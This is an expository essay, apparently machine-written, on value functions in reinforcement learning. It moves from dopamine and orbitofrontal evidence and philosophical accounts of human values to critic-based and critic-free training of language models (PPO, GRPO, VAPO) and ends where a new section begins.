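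If neurons differ in how heavily they weight good and bad surprises, they learn different predictions. Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice, with equal probability. A neuron that weights both kinds of surprise equally learns to predict 5 drops. One that gives good surprises three times the weight learns to predict 7.5, because three times the good surprise of 2.5 balances the bad surprise of 7.5. One that gives bad surprises three times the weight learns to predict 2.5. If 5 drops then arrive, the neuron predicting 2.5 should fire more than usual and the one predicting 7.5 should fire less.

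Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings of single neurons in the midbrains of mice. In one task, the size of the reward varied. Among the 16 neurons from one mouse, some fired significantly above baseline after a reward of 5 microlitres, while others fired significantly below it. Neurons that weighted good surprises more heavily also tended to need a larger reward before they fired above baseline, as the theory predicts. Simulated neurons that shared one prediction and differed only by random noise showed no such relationship.

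In another task, three cues signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. With the same three-to-one bias and a reward of 1, an optimistic neuron should predict 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96, so its response to the middle cue should be closer to its response to the best cue than to the worst. A pessimistic neuron should predict 0.04, 0.25 and 0.75, so its response to the middle cue should be closer to its response to the worst cue. The mice had neurons of both types.

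The evidence that the neurons differ is statistically strong, but the differences are subtle. Dabney and colleagues' model predicted firing slightly more accurately when they gave each neuron its own bias (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). In 2016, neuroscientists had concluded from the first task that all dopamine neurons share one response function. Dabney and colleagues attribute that result mainly to the larger rewards. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in the primate prefrontal cortex, where neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

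In both mouse tasks, each trial had a single outcome. The results therefore don't show whether a brain adds up rewards over months or years, as a value function for a career would have to. They also don't establish what dopamine is for. *Putting desire on a budget* describes a rival view, incentive salience, in which dopamine affects how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. A distribution of rewards, like an average, requires all rewards to be on the same scale.

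### Value signals in choice tasks

Hayden and Niv argue against that common scale in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item, which reinforcement learning calls reward, and not an expected total. But their objection also applies to Bellman value, because an agent that adds up juice, effort and delay seems to need to measure them all on one scale.

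The evidence for a common currency comes largely from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In a 2006 experiment, single neurons there responded to the value of different drinks regardless of taste. In 2016, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis had monkeys choose between pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice. A classifier trained on the neural activity identified the amount on offer better than chance.

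Hayden and Niv object that the neurons may have encoded which picture the monkey saw instead of what it was worth. A stricter test would show two pictures worth 0.05 ml each and check whether the neurons responded as they do to one picture worth 0.10 ml. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had tried it. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option when it appeared next to a better one and strongly when it appeared next to a worse one. Such a signal could result from a comparison, so it is poor evidence that the brain values each option separately before comparing them.

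People and animals can also choose well without a common scale. Someone looking for an apartment may compare apartments on price and consider size only if price doesn't decide it. A swarm of bees picks a nest site although no single bee knows what the site is worth overall. Sites differ in about 20 respects, each scout checks three or four of them, and scouts for different sites then compete for followers. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* goes further and proposes that people can compare options only with respect to particular goals or circumstances, because no universal scale exists.

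A defender of the common scale can always explain two inconsistent choices by saying that the person's values shifted between them. Hayden and Niv consider this circular, because such values add nothing to an explanation based on the person's recent history. Still, their argument shows mainly that the evidence is ambiguous, and they accept that the brain may calculate values when it needs to. By contrast, *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* holds that three decades of research have produced impressive support for the common-scale hypothesis. Researchers also disagree about action values. Fox and Loewenstein consider the neural evidence for them weaker than researchers once thought, while Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) defend that evidence in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*.

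### Learning a policy still requires value

Hayden and Niv suggest that animals may learn a policy directly. In an actor-critic model, four actions that lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the actor. The animal chooses well, but the weights don't show that the second action is worth twice as much as the first, or that the last two are equally good.

In a 2015 experiment, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought penalties less often. When the experimenters later mixed the pairs, people tended to prefer the less punishing option from the second pair to the less rewarding option from the first, even though the less punishing option had a worse average outcome. Values for the individual options cannot explain this preference, but a policy can, because the less punishing option had been the better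 one in its own pair.

An actor-critic model reproduces the effect without action values, but it still uses a value function, since its critic learns a value for each pair of options. Suppose the rewarding options win a point 75% or 25% of the time, and the punishing options lose a point 25% or 75% of the time. While choices are still random, the rewarding pair brings 0.5 points on average and the punishing pair −0.5, and the critic learns these averages as the pairs' values. The less rewarding option brings 0.25 on average, which is below its pair's value, so the actor's preference for it falls. The less punishing option brings −0.25, which is above its pair's value, so the actor's preference for it rises.

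Fox and Loewenstein argue that every policy-gradient method depends on value in some such way. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of a policy and $J$ for its expected return, the direction that improves the policy fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\,\big]$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely, and the action's value $Q^\pi$ determines how far to move.

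The simplest such method, REINFORCE, stores no table of values. When an episode ends, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action and uses the total in place of $Q^\pi$. Fox and Loewenstein point out that this total is a single-sample estimate of $Q^\pi$, which they call "volatile" because the agent discards it after the update.

Immediate rewards cannot replace returns. Under a rule based on immediate rewards, the worker from the first section would learn to stay in the unskilled job, while a rule based on returns favours training. The two rules agree only in tasks where each choice leads to a reward and has no later effects. Psychologists use such tasks very often, and Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this is why policy learning appears not to need value.

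Conversely, value-based methods store values and derive a temporary policy from them whenever they have to act. Both kinds of method alternate between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Policy learning is not clearly the simpler model of an animal. It may have fewer parameters to fit to the data, but it requires the animal to remember a whole episode before it can learn, while a temporal-difference learner can update after every step.

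How much this argument proves depends on what counts as representing value. Hayden and Niv could reply that an animal that adds up its rewards and then forgets the total stores no lasting values, and they would be right. But to add juice and effort together, the animal must still have measured them on a common scale, and Hayden and Niv doubt that such a scale exists.

### Changing the objective

Both families of methods need value because both maximise expected return. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that researchers who want to remove value from their models should question that objective instead of the algorithm. The objective assumes that animals are indifferent to risk, can observe the full state of a Markov environment, and discount the future exponentially. Experiments have challenged all of these assumptions, and Fox and Loewenstein say that value in the classical sense does not exist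 when the assumptions fail.

Some of these failures rule out a Bellman equation on the original state but not on a different one. An animal that can't observe the full state could have values for its beliefs about that state, and one with square-root utility could have values that depend on how much reward it has already earned. A neuroscientist should then look for signals of those values instead. An animal can still learn a policy without these changes to the state, as long as it can judge how well a whole episode went.

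Discounting shows how misleading a good match with the classical theory can be. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, model an animal as a collection of small learners, each with its own discount factor. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward $t$ steps away is

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t\, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

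Such an animal prefers 10 drops of juice now to 15 one step later, because the delay reduces the value of the 15 to 7.5. If both rewards are delayed by five more steps, it prefers the 15, which are then worth about 2.14, compared with 1.67 for the 10. No single discount factor can produce this reversal. Yet each small learner follows an ordinary temporal-difference (TD) rule, and the model's error signal matches dopamine recordings from standard conditioning experiments. An animal's dopamine signal can therefore look like a TD error even if the animal as a whole does not maximise any single discounted sum.

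### Needs and goals as set points

Reinforcement learning also assumes that somebody supplies the reward, but nobody does this for an animal in the wild. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield observe that the taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, so the animal has to work out for itself what the apple is worth. They call this the reward paradox.

Their solution starts from set points, the desired levels of things such as food, water and warmth. It builds on a model of physiological needs from 2014, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which defines a reward as whatever restores the body's internal equilibrium. Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to goals such as financial security or moral worth. If $\theta_t$ is the current internal state, $\theta^*$ is the set point and $\delta_t$ is the distance between them, then

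$$R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$$

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. Its straight-line distance from its set point is 5. A unit of water reduces that distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while a unit of food reduces it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53. After three units of water, the animal is still 3 units short of food but only 1 short of water. Another unit of the same water would now give a reward of only 0.16, and a unit of food 0.93, because the animal's needs have changed.

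Juechems and Summerfield present this as an alternative to maximising a scalar reward, but the two are closer than they look. The distance combines all the needs into one number, as a non-linear scalarisation does. If the state includes the animal's needs, the reward is also Markov, and its discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_{t+1} = \delta_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t\, \delta_{t+1}$$

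An animal that maximises this sum minimises its discounted total distance from the set point, so an ordinary Bellman learner would suffice. Juechems and Summerfield object that it is hard to regard a mood or a moral attitude as part of the external environment. But the state in an MDP only has to predict what happens next, and it can include facts about the agent.

In their main experiment, people managed a virtual zoo and chose between offers of lions and elephants. Their payment depended on the number of animals of the scarcer species, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2. Participants gave about equal weight to the sizes of the offers and to the imbalance in their zoo. Activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the imbalance, and activity in another part tracked how far a choice corrected it. This is modest evidence for natural set points, because the payment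 rule rewarded balance, so an agent that maximised money would also have kept track of both species. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that the animals were ultimately converted into a single currency.

A gambling experiment is more suggestive. The gambles were independent, so a player who cared only about expected winnings had no reason to remember earlier ones. Yet activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex tracked how much each person had accumulated. An agent whose attitude to risk depends on its wealth would need this information, but the signal alone does not show that people used it.

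The theory does not cover everything that people and animals pursue. Hungry animals drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value, and people eat dessert when they are full. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking something can be enough reason to pursue it. They also admit that they do not know how people acquire goals such as becoming a lawyer. They cannot say that people choose goals for their rewards, because in their theory the rewards come from approaching the goals.

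Because people have set points, no fixed number can represent what water or money is worth to someone. A program that models a person's values would have to estimate the person's goals and how far the person is from each of them.

### Values in how people divide up possibilities

A value function assigns numbers to states, and something has to determine what the states are. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the way people divide possibilities into states is part of what they value. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks the rule against mixing meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked herself whether to have something spicy instead, she might eat a different lunch.

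In a designed agent, the division can simply follow from the reward. Aronowitz describes robots in a hedge maze. One that trims the hedges has to represent their height, while one that only has to get out needs no more than a floor plan. The designer can choose the simplified representation $c$ with the highest

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is the utility of the best plan that the representation allows, and $C(c)$ is the cost of computing with it. The states then contain clues about what the robot values, but they only reflect its reward.

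People's divisions of experience into events also have other sources, including language. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving object changes direction, while German speakers often don't. In a 2018 study, French speakers who watched videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a change of direction as the start of a new event. Aronowitz argues that updating all such divisions whenever one's values change would take a lot of effort and be risky, so the divisions can still reflect older values. She concludes that these divisions are part of the basis of a person's values, because they influence choices and current rewards don't determine them.

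The evidence supports the premise about other sources better than it supports the conclusion. The study of French and German speakers shows that language affects how people divide up events, but Aronowitz found no study of whether abandoned values persist in this way. An old address book also contains clues about whom its owner once cared about, but it is not a form of caring. Her best reply is that divisions, unlike most old address books, continue to guide decisions.

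She illustrates this with Hamza, who wants to protect birds and is buying windows. Suppose a visibly coated window kills one bird a year and any other window kills nine, and that 60% of double-pane windows have the coating but only 40% of single-pane ones do. Hamza knows all this but classifies windows only as single-pane or double-pane. He expects 5.8 deaths a year from a single-pane window and 4.2 from a double-pane one, so he orders double panes. If he had sorted the windows by coating, he could have chosen one that kills only one bird a year. His estimates are correct for the states he uses, but he still fails to get what he wants.

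On the usual view, Hamza values birds fully and should change how he sorts windows. If he habitually ignored what matters to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent and let him resolve the conflict by changing either his habit or how much he cares about birds. Zaid picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects birds, and on her view this gives him a reason to start caring about them. She is not sure that this verdict is intuitive, but she thinks it is useful because it offers a way to criticise and improve values that are already consistent with one another.

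This affects how a program should model people. A program that copied Masha's current rewards but used its own states would stop tracking meat and dairy. If Aronowitz is right, it would leave out part of what Masha values. A program that copied Hamza's states as well as his rewards would also copy his mistake, so somebody has to decide which divisions between states the program should keep.

### What a person values, and why

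Even with the right states, a value function records how much someone values an outcome but not the reason. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, uses the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She doesn't enjoy being vaccinated. She values it because it makes flu less likely. In a simple version of his formula, the value of an outcome $o$ that affects one other outcome $x$ is

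$$V(o) = r(o) + \mathbb{E}[V_x \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[V_x \mid \text{not } o]$$

where $r(o)$ is the value of $o$ for its own sake and $V_x$ is the value of whether $x$ happens. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. If the vaccine reduces her risk from 10% to 2%, being vaccinated is worth $-2 - (-10) = 8$. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

Suppose a program watches Miriam and tries to infer her reward, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It may infer that being vaccinated is itself worth 8 to her. This predicts her appointment perfectly. But if the virus changes and the vaccine stops working, the program will keep booking vaccinations. A program that had inferred that she gets vaccinated to avoid flu would stop, and it could also predict that she would want a new drug that prevents flu.

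De Font-Reaulx regards such inferences as essential because most of what people value never shows in their behaviour. He would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. The same reasoning applies to disasters that have never happened, where there is no behaviour to learn from.

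The Bellman equation contains the missing reasons, because its right-hand side shows that vaccination matters through its effect on flu, but the resulting number omits them. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning with a model of the world has the basic tools to represent such relations. His objection therefore applies to a value function used alone or mistaken for a reward function. A better model still wouldn't settle which rewards a person has, since a reward of 8 for vaccination and a penalty of 100 for flu explain the same appointment. Nor would it settle whether a program should help a man to smoke if he wants to only because he wrongly believes that smoking is harmless.

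He also cites overwhelming evidence that the brain computes expected values in a basic currency, a claim that Hayden and Niv dispute. His main point can hold without that claim. Miriam can want the vaccine because she wants to avoid flu, even if her brain assigns no number to either.

### Reward as evidence of something hidden

Any chain of reasons has to end in something that a person values for its own sake. In his 2026 talk, de Font-Reaulx rejects two accounts of what that is. The first is that it is the brain's innate response to things like food, sex and injury. He objects that science and love would then be only means to those responses, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. The second, proposed by Juechems and Summerfield, is that it is the achievement of goals. He objects that this theory has to explain how anyone learns new ultimate goals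 without already having a target to learn from.

Chandra Sripada's account of loyalty in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* makes the first of these problems less serious. He describes how innate responses to companionship and displays of athletic skill can turn someone into a lifelong fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, so that the team itself becomes a source of reward. But he holds that learning can never change the innate basis of such attachments. He concludes that if people are reinforcement learning agents, which he considers an open question, they are not truly responsible for what they do.

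De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are only evidence, and makes this precise by assuming a hidden parameter $\theta$ that fixes the "basic value" $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of each step. Temporal-difference learning works as before, with the brain's reward signal $o$ in place of the reward. Under the usual conditions, the estimates converge to the correct values if the signal equals basic value on average, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[o \mid s,a,s'] = u_\theta(s,a,s')$. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, more experience will not correct the error. A person can still correct it by thinking. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, without having tasted anything. Pressing the button would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence and then believing it.

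The true value function still obeys a Bellman equation here, with basic value as its reward. But a program that measured people's reward signals and tried to maximise them would be pursuing evidence of basic value instead of basic value itself. To maximise basic value, the program would have to estimate it from those signals and from people's considered judgements, and allow for errors in both.

It is hard to say what would make an estimate of basic value wrong. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, which is to drive motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and says that we could explain Kurt's psychology completely even if nothing in the world were holy. But the proof of convergence assumes a true $\theta$ that the estimates approach. If nothing determines $\theta$ in Kurt's case, his reward signals are neither accurate nor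 misleading. For De Font-Reaulx, what makes such estimates accurate is a separate question.

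## Language models trained without a learned value function

Chatbots and coding assistants are probably the most widely used products of reinforcement learning, and many of their developers no longer train a critic to estimate the value function. This seems to count against the view that the value function unifies the field.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The state contains the whole history, so it is trivially Markov. Usually the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Developers typically set the discount factor to 1, so the value of a half-written answer in this example is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

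### The policy gradient and its baseline

The policy gradient, the direction that improves a policy fastest, has a short derivation. If $p_\theta(h)$ is the probability of a trajectory $h$ under a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $G(h)$ is its return, the expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_h p_\theta(h)\,G(h)$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_h p_\theta(h)\,G(h)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(h)$$

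The logarithm turns the probability of a trajectory into a sum with one term for each action and one for each response of the environment. Only the terms for the actions depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

A program can estimate this by generating answers, scoring them, and making every token of each answer more likely in proportion to that answer's score. The estimate is noisy. If one answer scores 10 and another 11, training strongly reinforces whichever one the model produces, and the better answer gains on the other only because training reinforces it 10% more.

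Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return reduces the noise. With a baseline of 10.5, the first answer gets −0.5 and the second +0.5. The baseline does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This works only if the baseline does not depend on the chosen action. A natural choice is the value of the state, $V(s_t)$. The return minus this value estimates the advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy's average. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how actor-critic methods learn the baseline with a second network.

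### Proximal policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and others introduced in 2017, is an actor-critic method. It became the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, including for OpenAI's InstructGPT, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, recount. A critic estimates the value after every token, and PPO combines its temporal-difference errors into an advantage:

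$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\quad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), written here without discounting. With $\lambda = 0$, the credit for a token is the change in the critic's estimate. With $\lambda = 1$, the later estimates cancel, leaving the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the token. A low $\lambda$ makes the credit less noisy but more affected by the critic's errors.

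PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of a token divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio within the given range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10 gains nothing from rising above 0.12.

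### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipped update but replaces the critic with a comparison between answers:

1. The model writes $G$ answers to the same prompt.
2. A reward model or a checking program gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation:

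$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Every token of answer $i$ receives the advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The update also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the first answer is 300 tokens long, every token gets +1, including any in a mistake the model later corrected. If all four answers had received the same reward, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

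The second answer might begin well and then go wrong. Suppose that a critic puts the chance of success at 0.5 for the prompt, 0.8 after a correct equation and 0.2 after an arithmetic slip. Treating each step as one action, the methods assign credit as follows:

| Step in the wrong answer | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the correct equation | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1 |
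| States the wrong result | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |

The correct equation is rewarded only in the first column. GRPO can still learn that such equations help, because they should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, but it needs many answers.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores that follow it. This restores some of the detail but requires a model that can judge individual steps.

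### Why developers dropped the critic

Memory was one reason for dropping the value function, since the critic in PPO is typically about as large as the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts three sets of weights for PPO (the policy, the reference model and the value function) and two for GRPO, excluding any reward model. DeepSeek used GRPO for its 671-billion-parameter model V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this avoided a critic that would normally have been as large as the policy. However, GRPO needs more answers per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

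The critic's estimates were also poor. *DeepSeekMath* points out that rewarding only the last token makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses what goes wrong in long answers. Developers commonly start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The estimates then rise as the text gets longer, so almost every token looks like an improvement. The usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 makes this worse, because a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own biased estimates.

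A 32-billion-parameter model trained using PPO with these settings scored only 5% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's answers became much shorter, and it stopped reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek had trained the same base model with GRPO and reached 47%. By June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* described GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents.

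### Repairing the critic

Yue and colleagues, at ByteDance, argue that the problem was bad critics rather than critics as such. Their method, VAPO, makes three changes to how PPO estimates value:

- Before training the policy, they train the critic on the final rewards of answers from a fixed policy.
- The critic then learns with $\lambda = 1$, so the final reward reaches every token undiminished. The policy uses a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise.
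- The policy's $\lambda$ depends on the answer's length $l$, according to $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. In both cases, the weights on the temporal-difference errors add up to 5% of the answer's length.

They add four techniques that have little to do with the critic, such as extra imitation of correct answers. To measure what each change contributed, they removed them one at a time:

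| Method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's result) | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct answers | 54 |

The collapse to 11% is strong evidence that an untrained critic was a large part of PPO's failure. VAPO's lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics, because about six of the ten points disappear without the imitation term, which a method with no critic could also use. VAPO also generated 16 answers per prompt, so its critic did not remove the need for groups. It matched DAPO's score in 60% as many steps. Three runs all peaked at 60 or 61%.

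Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, go further and train the critic only once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers normally fit a reward model to a fixed set of human judgements and then train a critic on its scores. No new judgements arrive during the second stage, so Huang and colleagues argue that the critic learns nothing that was not already in the data. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization, works as follows:

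1. It trains a "global value model" on the original judgements, using temporal-difference learning to predict the eventual score after each token.
2. The model also receives sample answers from the policy in question, as a clue to how well that policy would finish the text.
3. The method freezes the value model and trains the policy with PPO's clipped update, taking the advantages from the frozen model.

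In tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this method matched or beat existing ones on three chatbot benchmarks. It reduced memory use by 30–40% and training time by 30–45%.

A frozen value model can become inaccurate during training because value depends on the policy. If training raises a language model's chance of completing a half-finished proof from 20% to 80%, a frozen estimate of 0.2 becomes far too low. The sample answers may help, but the proof that the frozen model gives nearly the right gradient assumes that its estimates are accurate for the current policy. Huang and colleagues' argument about information also does not apply to maths or programming tasks in which a checker scores each new answer, because those scores are new evidence.

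### Long tasks with tools

An agent that repairs software may issue hundreds of commands before a test program scores the result. Giving every command equal credit is a much cruder approximation than giving equal credit to every part of a short answer. *LOGIGEN* (2026) points out that when a successful run includes harmful actions that the agent later undid, GRPO reinforces those too.

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO and PPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training with GRPO often collapsed abruptly, while PPO was more stable. They improved PPO further by treating each complete response as one action. When every token counts as an action, most steps add one token to the state, but a step that ends a response adds a block of output from the environment. They argue that the critic struggles to learn both kinds of transition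 at once. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for larger ones.

Groups also cause practical problems. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a complex environment often allows only one attempt per prompt, which leaves no others to compare it with. It proposes SAO, a method that learns from single attempts but needs a critic. According to *Li²SAO* (2026), SAO's developers found it essential to train the critic extensively beforehand.

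The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains the choice of PPO over GRPO for training a coding agent. The agent's software often splits one session into several training samples, for example when it summarises a long history, and these samples lack the common starting point that GRPO's group comparison needs. PPO's critic also makes it possible to penalise a single faulty command, and during training it can use information the agent lacks, such as test results and later turns.

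The last idea is risky because later events depend on the agent's action, so the proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged no longer applies. In the extreme case, a critic given the final reward could predict it perfectly at every step. If there were no other rewards, all temporal-difference errors would then be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

In *T1*, one of the largest examples, Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to operate a computer through text commands, with more than 300 tool calls in some tasks. They used PPO with one attempt per task and a critic as large as the agent, which they trained beforehand and gave a learning rate 30 times the agent's. The model's success rate on 89 held-out tasks rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The final score alone doesn't show how much the critic contributed, because the reward also mattered.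 An earlier training run that rewarded only complete success never improved on the starting model, whereas the successful run rewarded the number of tests passed.

Other results are less favourable to critics. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) found that, far from the end of a task, an ordinary PPO critic identified the better of two actions with an accuracy close to chance. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compared PPO, GRPO and its own method on tasks that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 turns. Its method is an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the model's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that score well.

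| Minimum turns | PPO | GRPO | Agentic ESOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 56.3% | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 15 | Collapsed | 40.6% | 53.1% |

All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/96, so PPO's lead at five turns may be only one test run over Agentic ESOpt and five over GRPO. Its collapse at 15 turns is harder to attribute to chance.

These findings fit with the successes of VAPO and T1. PPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a long task, whereas the critics in VAPO and T1 were trained beforehand, and T1's also had a more detailed reward. Critics are most useful in long tasks, where they are also hardest to train. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that learned values are heavily biased when rewards are rare and distant, and that GRPO cannot distinguish critical actions from irrelevant ones.

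Some researchers doubt that either problem needs a new estimator. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome can be enough in long tasks if the agent explores more during training. It also reports that methods in the PPO family are still used for large agents, so critics never went entirely out of use.

Some methods estimate value without a separate critic. *VinePPO* (2024) generates several endings from a partial answer and averages their rewards. If three of eight endings are correct, the estimate is 0.375. *AgentOPSD* (2026) obtains a similar signal for each turn from one pass through a teacher model. *GAGPO* (2026) returns to temporal-difference estimates but computes them from groups of attempts. *SAPO* (2026) uses a single network for the policy, the state value and the action value.

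### What remains of the value function

GRPO does without a learned value function, but it still aims to maximise an expected scalar reward. The group's mean reward is an estimate of the prompt's value under the current policy. In the example, the estimate from the four answers is 0.5. This estimate is rough. If the true chance of success is one half, the mean of four answers has a standard error of 0.25, compared with about 0.06 for 64 answers. GRPO uses value to learn and then discards it, as Fox and Loewenstein argued about policy-gradient methods in general.

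Without the division by the standard deviation, and before clipping or the penalty has any effect, the average GRPO update points in the same direction as the policy gradient. Because each answer contributes to its own baseline, the update's length is $1 - 1/G$ times the gradient's, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, or three quarters with four answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective slightly. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets about five times the weight of one that it solves half the time. In effect, GRPO maximises the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over all problems instead of the sum of $p$. Raising the chance of success on any problem still increases this sum, but maximising it may lead to a lower average success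 rate in exchange for better results on very hard or very easy problems. Yue and colleagues mention a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division.

Dropping the critic does not resolve any of the objections to scalar reward. A reward model that averages over disagreement among annotators has the same fault whether or not a critic learns from it.

GRPO's success without a learned value function weakens the claim that the value function is the field's common core, if that claim means that every successful system uses a learned value estimate or a Bellman equation. When a developer treats a whole answer to a maths problem as a single action, there is no later state from which to calculate the value of an earlier one, and GRPO works well without the Bellman recursion. It still shares the goal of maximising expected return with Q-learning and dynamic programming. The recursion becomes useful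 again when an agent acts over many turns, which is where developers are working hardest to make critics (learned value functions) reliable.

The value function can also explain the behavior of algorithms that don't learn one. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask why language models learn to write out their reasoning, although the reasoning earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world. They extend an MDP with "thought actions", which change only the agent's internal state. They prove that a step of policy improvement can select a thought only if the current policy has a higher value in the resulting internal state than in the present one. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time when it answers at once and 60% of the time after one step of reasoning. With a discount factor of 0.9, reasoning first is worth 0.54,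 compared with 0.3 for answering at once. If the model later learns to be right 60% of the time without reasoning, the extra step only delays the reward, and further training should remove it.

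## What could hold the field together

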